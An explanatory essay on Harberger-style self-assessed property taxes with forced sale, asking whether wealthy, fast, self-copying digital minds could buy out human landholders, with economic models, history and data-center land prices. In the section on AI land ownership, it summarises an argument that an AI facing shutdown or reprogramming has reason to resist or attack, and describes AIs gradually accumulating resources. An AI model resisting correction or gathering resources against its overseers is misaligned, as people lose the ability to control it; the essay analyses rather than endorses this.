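# Self-assessed property taxes with forced sale, and whether digital minds could use them to buy out human landholders

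## How the tax works and what digital bidders would change

Under a self-assessed tax with forced sale, owners register a price for their property, rather than having an official value it. They pay a fixed percentage of that price in tax each year and must sell to anyone who offers it. Economists also call this a Harberger tax, after the economist Arnold Harberger, or a common ownership self-assessed tax (COST).

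Suppose Marta owns a house and the tax rate is 2.5 percent a year. She enters $400,000 in a public register as her declared price, so she owes $10,000 a year in tax. A stranger who values the house at $450,000 then buys it from her for $400,000. This is a forced purchase, which means Marta cannot refuse to sell or raise her price once she knows somebody wants the house. The new owner then declares his own price and pays tax on it.

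The price Marta should declare depends on her reservation value, which is the lowest price at which she would willingly sell, and on the turnover rate, which is the chance that somebody buys the holding in a given year. Suppose her reservation value is $400,000. Declaring $300,000 instead of $400,000 would save her $2,500 a year, but she would risk losing the house for $100,000 less than it is worth to her. Declaring $600,000 would make her much safer, but her tax would be $15,000 a year.

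*Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2017) shows how the best price to declare depends on the tax rate and the turnover rate. With a turnover rate of 7 percent, roughly the paper's figure for business assets, and a tax of 2.5 percent, Marta pays $250 more tax every year if she declares $10,000 more than her house is worth to her. She also gains $700 a year on average, because in seven years out of a hundred a buyer pays her the extra $10,000. She loses nothing from the few buyers the higher price puts off, since they would have paid only what the house was worth to her. She therefore does best to declare somewhat more than that value. At a tax of 7 percent, the gain and the cost cancel out, and she does best to declare exactly what the house is worth to her. At a still higher rate, she does best to declare less and risk having to sell at that lower price.

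Proposals differ in their details. Harberger (1965), in *Issues of Tax Reform in Latin America*, suggested that the buyer pay perhaps 20 percent more than the declared value, which would give Marta $480,000. Posner and Weyl would let owners change their prices at any moment, through something like a phone app, and register several things as one lot if they are worth more together. A stranger could take anything an owner left off the register for nothing. The government may spend the revenue or pay it out as an equal dividend to everyone who counts as a member.

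The forced sale exists to prevent holdout, an owner's refusal to sell except at a price well above the reservation value. Under ordinary ownership, Marta might ask for $500,000 because she guesses the stranger could pay it. He will pay at most $450,000, so he leaves, and a sale that would have suited them both never happens. The damage is worse when a builder needs twenty adjoining plots and the last owner to sell can block the whole project. Economists call such losses failures of allocative efficiency, the degree to which things end up with those who will pay most for them. This measure takes no account of how much people need a thing or how they got their money.

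But the tax also reduces investment efficiency, the degree to which owners gain from improvements that are worth making. If Marta puts in a kitchen that makes the house worth $40,000 more, both to her and to any buyer, she has to declare $440,000 to protect it, and her tax goes up by $1,000 a year. A higher rate reduces holdout further but also discourages more improvements. Posner and Weyl think a rate of about 2.5 percent is right for many assets if only these two effects count, and a rate near 7 percent if the good uses of the revenue count too.

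### Other taxes and other takings

Under an ordinary property tax, an official assesses the house, and nobody acquires a right to buy it at that value. The owner therefore wants different valuations for different purposes. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) describes American homeowners as wanting a low assessed value for tax and a high appraisal when they sell or borrow against the house. Epstein (2014), in *The Use and Limits of Self-Valuation Systems*, finds a similar motive for concealment wherever the state taxes or takes land, and concludes that a workable scheme must "bite both ways", penalizing owners who state too much as well as those who state too little. Marta's declared price does this because it sets both her tax and the price at which she may have to sell.

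A land value tax applies to the site but not to improvements. If Marta's plot would fetch $150,000 bare, she owes tax on $150,000 whether it holds her house, a block of flats or nothing at all, and the new kitchen doesn't raise her bill. Henry George, the nineteenth-century American writer who turned this tax into a political movement, hoped it would fund all of government. Rich newcomers could still make the tax harder for Marta to pay by pushing up the value of her site, but she would decide whether and when to sell.

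Eminent domain, the American name for the state's power of compulsory purchase, also overrides an owner's refusal to sell. The state takes the property for a public purpose, and a court sets the price if the two sides disagree. Under the self-assessed tax, anyone can force a sale at the price the owner declared, without needing a purpose.

In law, a property rule forbids others to take a thing without the owner's consent, while a liability rule lets them take it if they pay a sum that a court sets. In *Between Property and Liability*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson places the self-assessed tax between these two extremes and adds that it would make eminent domain unnecessary. Posner and Weyl acknowledge that the tax departs far from ownership as most people understand it. Holders can exclude only those who will not pay the declared price, and Posner and Weyl liken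 them more to lessees than to owners.

### Where the idea came from

Sun Yat-sen, the first provisional president of the Chinese Republic, told a journalist in May 1912 that he would like landowners to set the value of their own land, with the government free to buy at that value if they set it too low. Taiwan Review's *Dr. Sun Yat-sen's Land Program and the Nationalization of Land* (1952) gives the plan in four steps: the owner declares a value; the government taxes it if it is not below the real value; the government buys at the declared value if it is; and later increases in value go to the state. Sun had in mind an initial rate of 1 percent, according to Progress and Poverty's *Henry George and Sun Yat-sen*. He put the declared price, the tax and the right of purchase into his party's 1924 Program of National Reconstruction, in an article that Taiwan Today quotes. Only the government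 could buy under Sun's plan, but Harberger, speaking at a conference on Latin American taxation in Santiago in December 1962, proposed letting any bidder buy. He wanted an assessment that cost little to run and left officials no room for corruption. He reported that lawyers objected strongly to making people sell against their will, and answered that an owner who has declared the price at which she would sell has no ground for complaint if she is paid 20 percent more. The economist Nicolaus Tideman in 1969 and the legal scholar Saul Levmore in 1982 developed the scheme further, Levmore still chiefly as a way to raise revenue. Posner and Weyl instead see the tax above all as a remedy for holdout, and they would extend it from land to factories, radio spectrum and, at low rates, even family heirlooms.

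No country applies the tax to all land. Epstein observed in 2014 that the academic interest had led to no attempt to use such schemes, "even on an experimental basis, in any active real estate market". Taiwan's land tax and Denmark's old toll on ships in the Sound come close, but with the government as the only buyer. Beliefs about the full version, in which anyone can buy, therefore rest mostly on theory.

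### Digital minds as bidders

That theory was developed with human buyers in mind. A digital mind is an artificial agent, or an emulated human brain, that runs on computers and has aims of its own. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) mainly discusses minds that are conscious and so have moral claims on us. To make a forced purchase, a digital mind needs only aims that land or energy would serve, money, and the legal capacity to own property, whether or not it is conscious.

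No digital mind owns land in its own right today. In July 2026, Delaware officials proposed a type of company that an AI agent would run and that could hold and sell property in its own name, but each company would still have one human or corporate member, according to Stan (2026) in *Delaware AIC*. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, count at least four other states that prohibit AI personhood, and the sponsors of a 2026 Missouri Senate bill proposed to bar AI systems from holding title to any property, including real estate. The question about human holders, meaning biological humans who own land or rights to energy, therefore assumes that the law has changed and that digital minds can buy.

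If they could, they would differ from Marta's stranger in wealth, in speed of decision and in being able to copy themselves.

Wealth is the least straightforward of these. Shulman and Bostrom expect an economy of digital minds to be many orders of magnitude richer than today's. They also point out that if people keep making such minds until the last one earns only its running costs, wages will fall toward that level, which may be too low for a human to live on. The typical digital mind might then be poor, but it could still outbid a human because it gets so much more out of the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom imagine an energy budget that keeps one human alive for a month or ten digital minds running for a year. A unit of energy would then support 120 times as much digital life as human life, and land with a power station or server hall would be priced accordingly. The total that digital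 minds and their backers can bid for a given acre therefore matters much more than the wealth of any one of them.

Computer clocks run millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, a digital mind would do nearly three years of human thinking in a day. Marta may look at her declared price once a year, when the tax is due, while a digital bidder could reconsider its offers for her house and every other house on the register many times in one morning. The register would make this easy. Posner and Weyl, thinking of human developers, describe a buyer who draws a shape on a map and immediately sees what all the land inside it would cost, without revealing any interest to the owners.

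Copying affects both the number of bidders and how similar they are. Software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it, so a population of digital minds could grow as much within part of a human lifetime as human populations do over centuries. Claudio Zucca, writing about liability for accidents, points out that many AI entities run on the same underlying model, so one defect can cause harm across all of them at once (abstract reprinted in Solum 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*). The same point applies to buying. Human buyers come one at a time, for unrelated reasons such as a new job, a divorce or a third child, so Marta can treat her turnover rate as a fairly steady 7 percent. A thousand copies of one mind may all conclude in the same week that they want land beside the same power line. Her chance of losing the house that year could then rise from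 7 percent to near certainty, and she could not have predicted this from last year's turnover rate.

Suppose digital bidders want Marta's plot for a server hall and would pay up to $4 million for it. If she leaves her declared price at $400,000, she loses the house as soon as one of them sees the price. To stop them all from buying it, she must declare more than $4 million, which raises her tax from $10,000 a year to over $100,000.

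The owner chose $400,000 when that sum would buy a similar house a few streets away. If the same bidders have also bought the houses there and in the next town, it no longer will, so she has grounds for complaint even though, as an economist may point out, she received the price she named. A fast enough buyer could finish buying before she or anyone else thought to register a higher price.

Posner and Weyl cite English enclosure as a type of compulsory purchase, and repeat the historical argument that it may have helped England industrialize before France. English radicals called it robbery. Under a self-assessed tax, every owner who was bought out would at least receive a price they had set themselves, under a law that applied to everyone. It remains an open question whether a series of lawful, compensated sales can amount to dispossession.

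## The case for letting anyone buy at the declared price

Posner and Weyl trace holdout to monopoly. The owner of a factory or a house is the only person who can sell it, so she prices it as a monopolist would. Their article takes its title from William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist who called property "only another name for monopoly".

Posner and Weyl give the example of a factory in the American rust belt that is worth $2.4 million to its owner and typically $3.6 million to a buyer. One buyer comes along every three months, and some would pay much more than others, so the owner does best to ask $4.8 million and wait about two years for a buyer willing to pay that. If she had asked $2.4 million, a typical buyer would have had the factory 21 months sooner and made better use of it. Posner and Weyl put the loss at $5,000 a month, or $105,000 in all. If this happens every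 five years, the losses over the factory's life come to about 12 percent of its appraised value, which they reckon is roughly twice the loss on a typical business asset.

Better bargaining would not solve the problem. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for one owner and one possible buyer who each know only their own value for the property. If neither can be sure that the buyer values it more, the owner is free to refuse, and no outsider subsidizes the deal, then no bargaining procedure guarantees a sale whenever the buyer does value it more. An owner who names the price will ask for more than her minimum, and a buyer who names it will offer less than his maximum, so some of these sales fail. A price set by an outsider can also prevent them, because the outsider knows neither value.

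The dispute over the web address delta.com shows how long it can take to buy property that has no declared price. DeltaComm, a small internet company, registered the name in 1993 and began hearing from people who wanted airline tickets. It could not agree on a price with Delta Air Lines and sold the name to Delta Financial, which the airline then sued. The airline got the name after four years. Posner and Weyl estimate that the purchase would have taken a minute if the register had listed a declared price.

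### Between owning and renting

One solution is to have no private owners. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that an auction can allocate commonly owned property efficiently. In Posner and Weyl's example, the government owns every apartment block and auctions one-year leases. Bidding for each apartment rises until one person is left. The winner's price depends on when the last rival dropped out, so nobody gains by dropping out early, and the apartment goes to whoever will pay the most for a year in it. Last year's tenant can't hold out because they have to bid like everyone else.

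She also has little reason to look after the place. If she repaints the walls, her rivals will value the apartment more too, so at the next auction she must either bid more to keep it or lose it to somebody else. She pays the whole cost of the work and gets little of the benefit. Vickrey's commons achieves complete allocative efficiency but sacrifices investment efficiency, and private ownership does the reverse.

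Posner and Weyl found a middle way in the economics of breaking up partnerships. Two partners each bid for the firm, and the higher bidder buys the other's share at the average of the two bids. A partner who owns 60 percent and expects a 60 percent chance of winning has no reason to exaggerate her bid. If she wins, a higher bid makes her pay more for the other 40 percent. If she loses, it raises the price she gets for her 60 percent. The two effects cancel. She also keeps 60 percent of the value of any improvement she makes, whether she wins or loses.

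A homeowner can't share ownership of her house with its next buyer, because she doesn't know who that will be. Under the self-assessed tax, she shares it with the public instead. Paying the tax each year amounts to buying back a share of the house at the price she declared, and that share equals the tax rate.

Posner and Weyl's main example has a tax of 30 percent and a 30 percent chance each year that somebody appears who values the asset more than its owner does. Because the two rates match, the owner declares exactly her reservation value, as Marta does at 7 percent. At that price, anyone who values the asset more than she does can buy it, and no one else will want to.

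Now suppose the asset is worth $100,000, will last only this year, and would be worth $200,000 to her and to any buyer if she spent $75,000 on it. The improvement is worth making. But she would have to declare $100,000 more, which would add $30,000 to her tax. She would keep only $70,000 of the added value, less than the $75,000 she spent, so she doesn't make the improvement. At a tax of 10 percent, she would keep $90,000 and make the improvement.

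The lower rate brings back some holdout, but does less damage than one might expect. Suppose that, before any improvement, one possible buyer appears in the year. His value is equally likely to be anything from $30,000 to $130,000, so there is a 30 percent chance that he values the asset at more than her $100,000.

| Tax rate | Price she declares | Chance of a sale | Average loss from missed sales |
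|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $115,000 | 15% | $1,125 |
| 10% | $110,000 | 20% | $500 |
| 30% | $100,000 | 30% | $0 |

The 10 percent tax recovers $625 of the $1,125, or five-ninths, although it is a third as high as the tax that recovers the full amount. The sales it makes possible are the most valuable of the missed sales, those to buyers who would pay between $110,000 and $115,000.

A low tax rate also does little harm to investment, for a similar reason. A 30 percent tax stops every improvement that costs more than 70 percent of the value it adds, while a 10 percent tax stops only those that cost more than 90 percent. If costs are evenly spread, the lower tax stops a third as many improvements, and each would have brought a third as much net benefit on average, so the loss is one-ninth as large. By the same logic, a very small tax is always better than none if only missed sales and missed improvements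 matter.

### How high the tax should be

The rates come from a mathematical model by Weyl and the economist Anthony Lee Zhang. *Ownership of the Means of Production* (Weyl and Zhang 2016) follows a single asset through a long line of owners. Each year one new buyer arrives, and the owner can't see how much that buyer values the asset. The owner declares a price and pays the tax, and the buyer either takes the asset at that price or leaves for good. Whoever ends up with the asset usually values it slightly less the next year, as when a firm gradually loses its edge in working an oilfield.

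They chose their figures to resemble real markets. With no tax, 5 percent of assets change hands each year, about the rate for American manufacturing plants. The standard deviation of what buyers will pay is 20 percent of the average, close to what economists have found in auctions of drilling rights and highway contracts. Investment accounts for 40 percent of the asset's value.

On these figures, the best tax is 3.5 percent, which raises the asset's value to people by 4.1 percent. A tax of 2.5 percent raises it by 3.9 percent. Weyl and Zhang ran eight versions, with investment making up between zero and 70 percent of the asset's value. The best rate varied from 1.5 to 7.6 percent, but a tax of 2.5 percent always achieved at least three-quarters of the best rate's gain. They therefore suggest setting the tax at about half the turnover rate observed in existing private markets. Officials could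 do this without knowing how much anyone values an asset. The rule is also cautious, because holdout already keeps private turnover below its efficient level.

Posner and Weyl add that in most versions the tax captures 70 to 90 percent of the largest possible gain in allocative efficiency, and that lost investment offsets only 10 to 20 percent of this. A 2.5 percent tax probably can't reach the top of that range. In the main version of the 2016 draft, capturing more than 70 percent of the possible gain requires a tax of about 7 percent. Weyl and Zhang estimate the total benefit of a 2.5 percent tax on all capital at about 1 percent of national income. Posner and Weyl, who also include the benefits of using the revenue well, estimate it at 5 percent.

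The results are weaker for homes. Weyl and Zhang modeled owners who value their home at a fairly steady amount until something makes them want to move, when that value drops to zero. No single rate suits such owners, because the efficient tax is very high for those ready to leave and very low for those who are settled. The best rate falls to 2.9 percent and the gain to 2.7 percent. They conclude that the tax suits business assets better than private housing, though they still expect it to do some good for housing.

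In the model, all buyers draw their values from the same distribution and every owner after the first was once a buyer, so owners and bidders are the same sort of people at different times. The model also assumes that everyone can always afford the tax. It therefore can't show what would happen if digital minds entered the bidding as a separate and much richer group.

It does cover competition among buyers, which counts against the tax. Suppose several buyers bid in an auction, with the owner's declared price as the minimum. The tax rate that allocates the asset best is then the chance that exactly one of them values it more than she does. If two or more do, their bidding sets the price and her declared price has no effect. With a single buyer who has a 30 percent chance of valuing the asset more, the best rate is 30 percent. With twenty such buyers it is under 1 percent, and it keeps falling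 as more join. Weyl and Zhang cite a study of used-car auctions, a fairly competitive market, which lost only 2 to 4 percent of the possible value to hidden information. A crowd of digital bidders, any of whom could use Marta's plot, would therefore weaken the argument for taxing her, unless one of them needed that particular plot to complete a site.

Weyl and Zhang also considered letting owners refuse to sell but having the government pay them a bonus for each completed sale. A bonus of the right size would affect prices the same way as the tax and need not discourage improvements. They rejected the idea because officials would have to know how buyers' valuations are distributed, and because two people could sell the same thing back and forth to collect the bonus.

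Posner and Weyl nevertheless recommend 5 to 10 percent for most assets, because they also count the revenue, which could replace more harmful taxes or pay for public goods. With these benefits included, the best rate is close to the turnover rate. The rate could also be higher if owners could deduct improvements. In their example, $10,000 of verified maintenance on a house declared at $150,000 and taxed at 10 percent cuts the bill from $15,000 to $14,000. They hoped that sensors and automated analysis of street photographs would make such checks cheap. Their book *Radical Markets* uses 7 percent. On Econlib, the economist David Henderson called that rate stiff and the property proposal "absolutely horrific".

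They would also vary the rate by type of asset. They would tax heirlooms at a low rate because these should seldom change hands, and urban land at a high rate because it is often most useful when a builder can combine plots. Human holders would thus pay higher rates on some of the land that digital bidders would most want to combine.

Later work on the idea has focused on public resources. *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses* (Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang 2017) proposed a charge of 10 to 20 percent a year on licenses to use part of the radio spectrum. At 10 percent, a tenth of the license reverts to the government each year. The holder buys it back at a price she chooses, and anyone may buy the whole license for ten times that price. *Depreciating Licenses* (Weyl and Zhang 2022), the published successor to their draft, extends this to fishing and mineral rights. This narrower proposal suits oil and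 gas licenses but not a family's house, because the government already owns the resources and can attach the condition before anyone has come to depend on them.

### A fee for exclusion, a rent for stability

Steve Randy Waldman had proposed much the same tax in January 2014 for a different reason. In Interfluidity's *Tax price, not value*, he describes property as mainly a right to keep other people out, which harms anyone who could have used the thing. The owner of a Ferrari does no real harm by keeping it to himself. But a company that keeps a patented medicine off the market in poor countries may do a great deal of harm, and so may homeowners who prevent denser building in a crowded city. Waldman would charge a fee on patents and real estate but not on most other property. Owners who declare a low price would pay a smaller fee because excluded people could buy the property more easily.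 Under his proposal, owners therefore choose between paying a higher fee and accepting a greater risk of a forced sale.

He recognized that this would be hard on people with little cash, who might declare less than it would take to compensate them for losing their homes. He answered that they already struggle with ordinary property taxes, and that the details of the tax would have to provide the remedy. The owner of a small software company replied in the comments that he could not afford tax on what his patents might one day be worth, and that if he declared less, the investors he was negotiating with could buy the patents. The owner predicted "a massive transfer of power to capital holders".

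Robin Hanson discusses Posner and Weyl's version in *Yay Stability Rents*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He prefers not to call the charge a tax, because raising money is not his main reason for wanting it. An owner who declares a price gives everyone else an option to buy, and the option is worth more to them when the price is lower. If she declares a higher price, she pays a higher charge but is more likely to keep the property, so Hanson calls the charge a stability rent. She can't guarantee that she will keep it, because that would require an infinite rent.

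Hanson regards this as a change of degree, since owners already pay to repair and store their things and risk losing them to theft or eminent domain. He compares people who object to the rent with polluters who would rather not pay for the harm they do. One of his readers replied that the rent would take money from people with roots in a place and give it to people without them, and that those with roots are probably the larger and poorer group. To ease the burden, Hanson would refund the rent among similar owners.

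Waldman and Hanson both count what other people would gain from a property as part of the cost of keeping them out. If Marta values her house at $400,000 and the highest rival bidder would pay $450,000, her staying costs at most $50,000 by this measure. If digital bidders would pay $4 million, it costs $3.6 million, even though she has only gone on living there. The comparison with pollution is persuasive if a bid shows how much the land would benefit the bidder, but much less so if it mainly shows how much money the bidder has.

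### The advocates' replies on hardship

Posner and Weyl point out that few people are secure in their homes now. A lender can force out a borrower who misses payments, a landlord can decline to renew a lease, and the government can take a house and pay only its market price. An owner's declared price can at least include the value she places on the house beyond what the market would pay.

They do not think strong attachment to possessions is very common, and they expect less of it once people come to think of their things as leased. Weyl and Zhang formalize this argument. Suppose Marta is considering planting a garden that only she would enjoy. The garden is worth planting only if she is likely to stay, so if the tax makes that less likely, it is efficient for her to spend less on it. This holds however rich the buyers are. But the argument covers only how much she should invest in a home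 she may lose, and it does not address the loss to a woman who planted her garden thirty years ago.

Posner and Weyl expect renters to benefit, and nearly 40 percent of American families were renting when they wrote. Buyers would pay only a quarter to a half of present prices because they would expect to owe the tax each year, so a family would need to borrow far less to buy a house. If a tax of 10 percent cut the price by two-thirds, the yearly bill would be a little over 3 percent of the old price, compared with the 6 percent or so that a typical household was paying in property tax and mortgage payments. This assumes that the family is bidding against others of roughly similar means. The tax lowers what each buyer will pay, but rich enough newcomers could still push the price beyond what the family can borrow.

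For owners who are short of cash, Posner and Weyl suggest insurance. A private firm would pay the tax in return for a share of the gain if the house were sold, and broader policies could cover a rise in local prices. They admit that the first kind works only for people who accept some chance of having to sell. Both kinds also depend on bids staying low enough for ordinary premiums to cover, and on prices not rising everywhere at once. An insurer that had to pay $100,000 a year to keep Marta in her house would strongly prefer that she sell it. If digital bidders drove up land prices across a whole country in one month, the policyholders would all claim together.

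A delay before handover is the protection that depends least on the buyer's wealth. Owners might get a few months to move out, as tenants facing eviction often do. Posner and Weyl also describe a stronger version, in which an owner can reserve a period of up to a year or two. Buyers get a last chance to take the house before the period begins. After that, the owner may raise her price but not lower it, and anyone who claims the house at the current price must wait until the period ends to move in. The wait would be the same for a thousand digital minds as for one human buyer. Marta would have time to look for another home, though she might not find one she could afford, and a fast bidder could still lock in the price before she knew that anyone was interested.

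Supporters also worry little about owners who misjudge their price. They argue that people already make similar guesses about pensions, mortgages and when to sell a house, that software could suggest a figure, and that a small mistake would cost little. That is reasonable when most bids are close to what the owner would accept. But an owner who has never heard of the new bidders could be wrong by a factor of ten.

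Some early readers of the article worried that a rich man could, out of spite, force a poorer enemy to sell him a piece of jewelry she loved. Posner and Weyl reply in a footnote that the tax on such things would be very low, so she could protect the jewelry cheaply by declaring a high price. If he bought it anyway, they argue, she should feel fully compensated, and he would have done her no more harm than by offering her asking price today. They add that the law could deal with abuses as they arose, as it already does with neighbors who put up fences out of spite.

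The point about compensation holds however rich the enemy is, provided the owner can afford to declare what the thing is worth to her. If she would part with a ring for $20,000 and the tax is 0.5 percent, declaring that price costs her $100 a year. The point about protection, however, assumes that she and the enemy have roughly similar means. Deterring an enemy who would spend $40,000 would cost her just over $200 a year, but deterring one who would spend $10 million would cost more than $50,000 a year. Under ordinary ownership, she can refuse either enemy at no cost.

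## The case that human land would pass to digital minds

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong worried that AIs might be "radical Georgists", followers of Henry George who would tax land heavily, and that the commenter would be unable to pay because "my flat could easily contain several hundred server racks". Under a self-assessed tax with forced sale, the AIs could get the flat more directly, by buying it.

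No published work appears to make the whole argument about this tax. The version below combines claims from several authors, most of whom were writing about something else, with inferences that none of them made.

1. Digital minds, or firms that they run, can own property and bid for it.
2. They come to hold most of the world's wealth.
3. They want the same land and energy that humans now use.
4. Human holders cannot afford the tax on a price high enough to deter them.
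5. Humans who have sold cannot buy back in.
6. Nothing moves holdings in the other direction.

If all six are true, human land passes to digital minds through individual legal sales, at prices the owners chose.

### Whether digital minds could own land

The most developed case for giving AIs property rights is based on human safety. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the fact that a company may shut down or reprogram any AI system whose goals differ from its own. A capable system therefore has reason to resist, and people have reason to act before it does. In their illustration, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, even though both would be better off if neither did.

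Trade can be worth more than an attack because it can continue indefinitely. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges bring each side more than the 5,000 an attacker could hope for. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make enforceable contracts, own property and sue for harm. Property rights matter because a contract is worth little to a party whose earnings anyone may seize. Corporations already have these rights without being human or conscious.

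American legislators have mostly opposed AI personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills against it in twelve states since 2022, four of which (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have made them law. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to real estate, and would give anything an AI system acquires to the person responsible for it.

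Companies are the most likely way around such laws. According to AI Frontiers, the bans leave open whether agents that are not legal persons may run a corporation, which is a legal person and can buy land. The Ohio bill would close part of this gap by barring AI systems from serving as directors or officers, and so would Missouri's, according to *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (Didonna, 2026). But a company with human directors could still buy Marta's house on an AI's advice and fill the plot with servers.

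The first premise is therefore fairly likely to be true if it covers companies that AIs run in practice. But those companies would still have human shareholders, who would own the land and collect the profits. Marta's house would pass to richer humans. It could pass to digital minds only if the law later let them own companies or land.

### How they might come to hold most of the wealth

Salib and Goldstein see small contracts as a way for AIs to gather resources gradually, one unit of computing power after another, instead of seizing everything at once. In a shorter piece, Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, they give the example of AIs consuming half of all resources. They argue that humans would still be better off once free AI labor had made the economy more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. They would deal with inequality by taxing large fortunes, whether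 humans or AIs held them. AI Frontiers lists the same accumulation among the dangers of AI personhood, but adds that a powerful enough AI might accumulate resources without legal status.

Shulman and Bostrom give a moral reason why digital minds might end up with far more than half. They define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Besides needing few resources and thinking fast, digital minds might feel pleasures more intense than any human's. A simple utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would then have to give them everything and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend this, and suggest instead that super-beneficiaries might get 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent. The utilitarian would lose almost nothing, and humans might find the result at least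 90 percent as good as having everything, because the economy would be so much larger.

A larger economy can give humans more medicine, travel and entertainment, but not more land on Earth. Suppose humans held 0.01 percent of all wealth and spent the same fraction of their wealth on land as digital minds did. At market prices, they would get about 0.01 percent of the world's land, or less than two square meters each. People could therefore be very rich by present standards and still lose almost every auction for land. Shulman and Bostrom do not propose dividing land this way, and they think human property rights may deserve special protection.

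A super-beneficiary may have a strong moral claim to land but no money to bid for it. Such claims could still make it harder to defend human land from buyers who do have money. If a hectare of servers supported thousands of excellent lives, an official who accepted the utilitarian argument would have little reason to stop the sale.

The second premise is uncertain. Humans own the companies that build AI systems today, and Salib and Goldstein would consider letting those companies keep a share of what their systems earn. Much of the new wealth could then stay with human investors, though that would not help Marta much unless she was one of them.

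### What land is worth to each side

The third premise has better evidence, because companies already buy land to run AI. American cropland was worth an average of $6,020 an acre in 2026 and rented for $160 an acre a year, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Farmland Value*. That is about $15,000 a hectare to buy and $400 a year to rent. A hectare of good Iowa land yields roughly 13 tonnes of corn a year. The corn contains about 55 megawatt-hours of food energy, enough calories for some fifty people for a year.

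An average hectare covered with fixed solar panels would yield about 1,100 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, based on figures for large American plants in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV* (Bolinger and Bolinger, 2022). This equals a steady supply of about 125 kilowatts, and is twenty times the energy in the corn. One hectare of panels produces as much energy as 31 hectares of corn grown for ethanol, according to a Cornell study described in pv magazine USA's *Ethanol corn uses farmland area the size of New York* (2025).

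Using land to produce more energy can still earn less profit. In Ag Data News' *Should Farmers Plant Solar Panels or Corn?*, solar panels bring in almost seven times as much revenue per acre as corn, but they lose $5,103 an acre because the power costs $47 per megawatt-hour to generate and sells for $26. Corn earns a profit of $170 an acre before the cost of the land. On those figures, the field would be worth more under panels than under corn if the power sold for about $48 per megawatt-hour.

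Data center operators could probably pay that. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* puts the cost of a new center at $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt, without the AI chips. Even at the low end, building a center that ran at full power for fifteen years would cost about $68 for each megawatt-hour it used. An extra $22 per megawatt-hour for electricity would be a modest addition to the cost of the building and chips.

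Servers need far less land than the solar panels that could power them. Developers plan a 1.8-gigawatt data center campus on 795 acres in Joliet, Illinois, according to Datacentres.com Research's *Market Intelligence* (2026). Fixed solar panels that supplied that much power all year would cover about 35,000 acres, 44 times the area of the campus. The operator would also need batteries for the nights.

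The same is true of the LessWrong commenter's flat. A standard server rack takes up about 0.7 square meters, so a 70-square-meter flat could hold nearly a hundred racks with no gaps between them, or perhaps 28 with aisles for access and cooling. "Several hundred" would need a much bigger flat. Racks of current AI chips can draw 100 kilowatts each, so even 28 would use as much electricity as two thousand American homes, which is more than an ordinary block of flats could supply. Powering them with solar would take 22 hectares of panels. Digital bidders would therefore have more use for open farmland and sites with a strong grid connection than for single flats, unless they could buy the whole block and knock it down.

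Data center developers already buy out homeowners. Stream Data Centers bought and demolished 55 homes in Elk Grove Village, Illinois, according to *Servers Over Shelter*, an article from the National Association of Home Builders. In March 2026, another developer reportedly offered homeowners in Ashburn, Virginia, about $4.4 million an acre for a neighborhood of roughly 130 acres. At that price, the owner of a house on a quarter of an acre would receive $1.1 million.

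NAHB, which represents builders who are outbid for such land, lists several completed sales in northern Virginia at similar prices. Microsoft paid about $3.75 million an acre for one site in 2024, and an investment firm paid $6.3 million an acre for another in 2025, both for land that might have been used for houses. The median price of land in the same two counties was around $100,000 an acre, but NAHB admits that the medians are not a fair comparison with sites that already have permission, power and water.

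Data center developers can afford high land prices because land is a small part of their costs. According to CRE Daily, the site accounts for 7 percent of the cost of a new center, and electrical equipment accounts for 21 percent. At the density of the Joliet campus, 7 percent comes to between $1.4 million and $3.7 million an acre. Paying twice as much for the site would add just 7 percent to the total cost. House builders can't raise their bids in the same way, because families can pay only so much for the finished home.

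These buyers are human-owned companies, so the prices they pay reflect what land is worth for computing, regardless of who owns the computers. Digital minds that owned themselves would presumably value a good site at least as highly if the law let them build there, but buying a house does not by itself give the buyer permission to replace it with a server hall.

### Deserts, seabeds and space

Digital minds might not want human land, since they need no schools, soil or mild weather. Data center developers now pay mostly for electricity. CoStar News' *Prices for land with power access jump 51%* (2026) reports that the price of land with access to power rose 51 percent in the main American markets, and Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026) finds a widening gap between sites with power and sites without. Developers are already moving toward cheaper places. CRE Daily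 reports $91 billion of construction under way in newer markets and another $631 billion planned.

Deserts have strong sunlight and few residents. The seabed has cold water to carry away heat, though power would have to come from elsewhere. Space has the most energy by far, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Bostrom and Shulman write in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that the overwhelming majority of future resources, even within the solar system, lie in outer space.

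Good alternative sites would lower the bids for human land. A digital mind would pay no more for Marta's plot than it would gain by using it instead of the next best site. Suppose a server hall would be worth $4 million on her plot, before the cost of the land, and $3.9 million in a desert where the land costs $10,000. The bidder would then offer her at most $110,000, and she could keep her house by declaring what it is worth to her. The bidder would offer $4 million only if the desert were almost useless.

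The alternatives are evidently not that good at present, since companies pay millions of dollars an acre in Virginia even though the United States has plenty of desert. An existing grid connection saves them a long wait, because some transformers now take 68 to 113 weeks to arrive. Digital minds that thought much faster than humans might be even less willing to wait.

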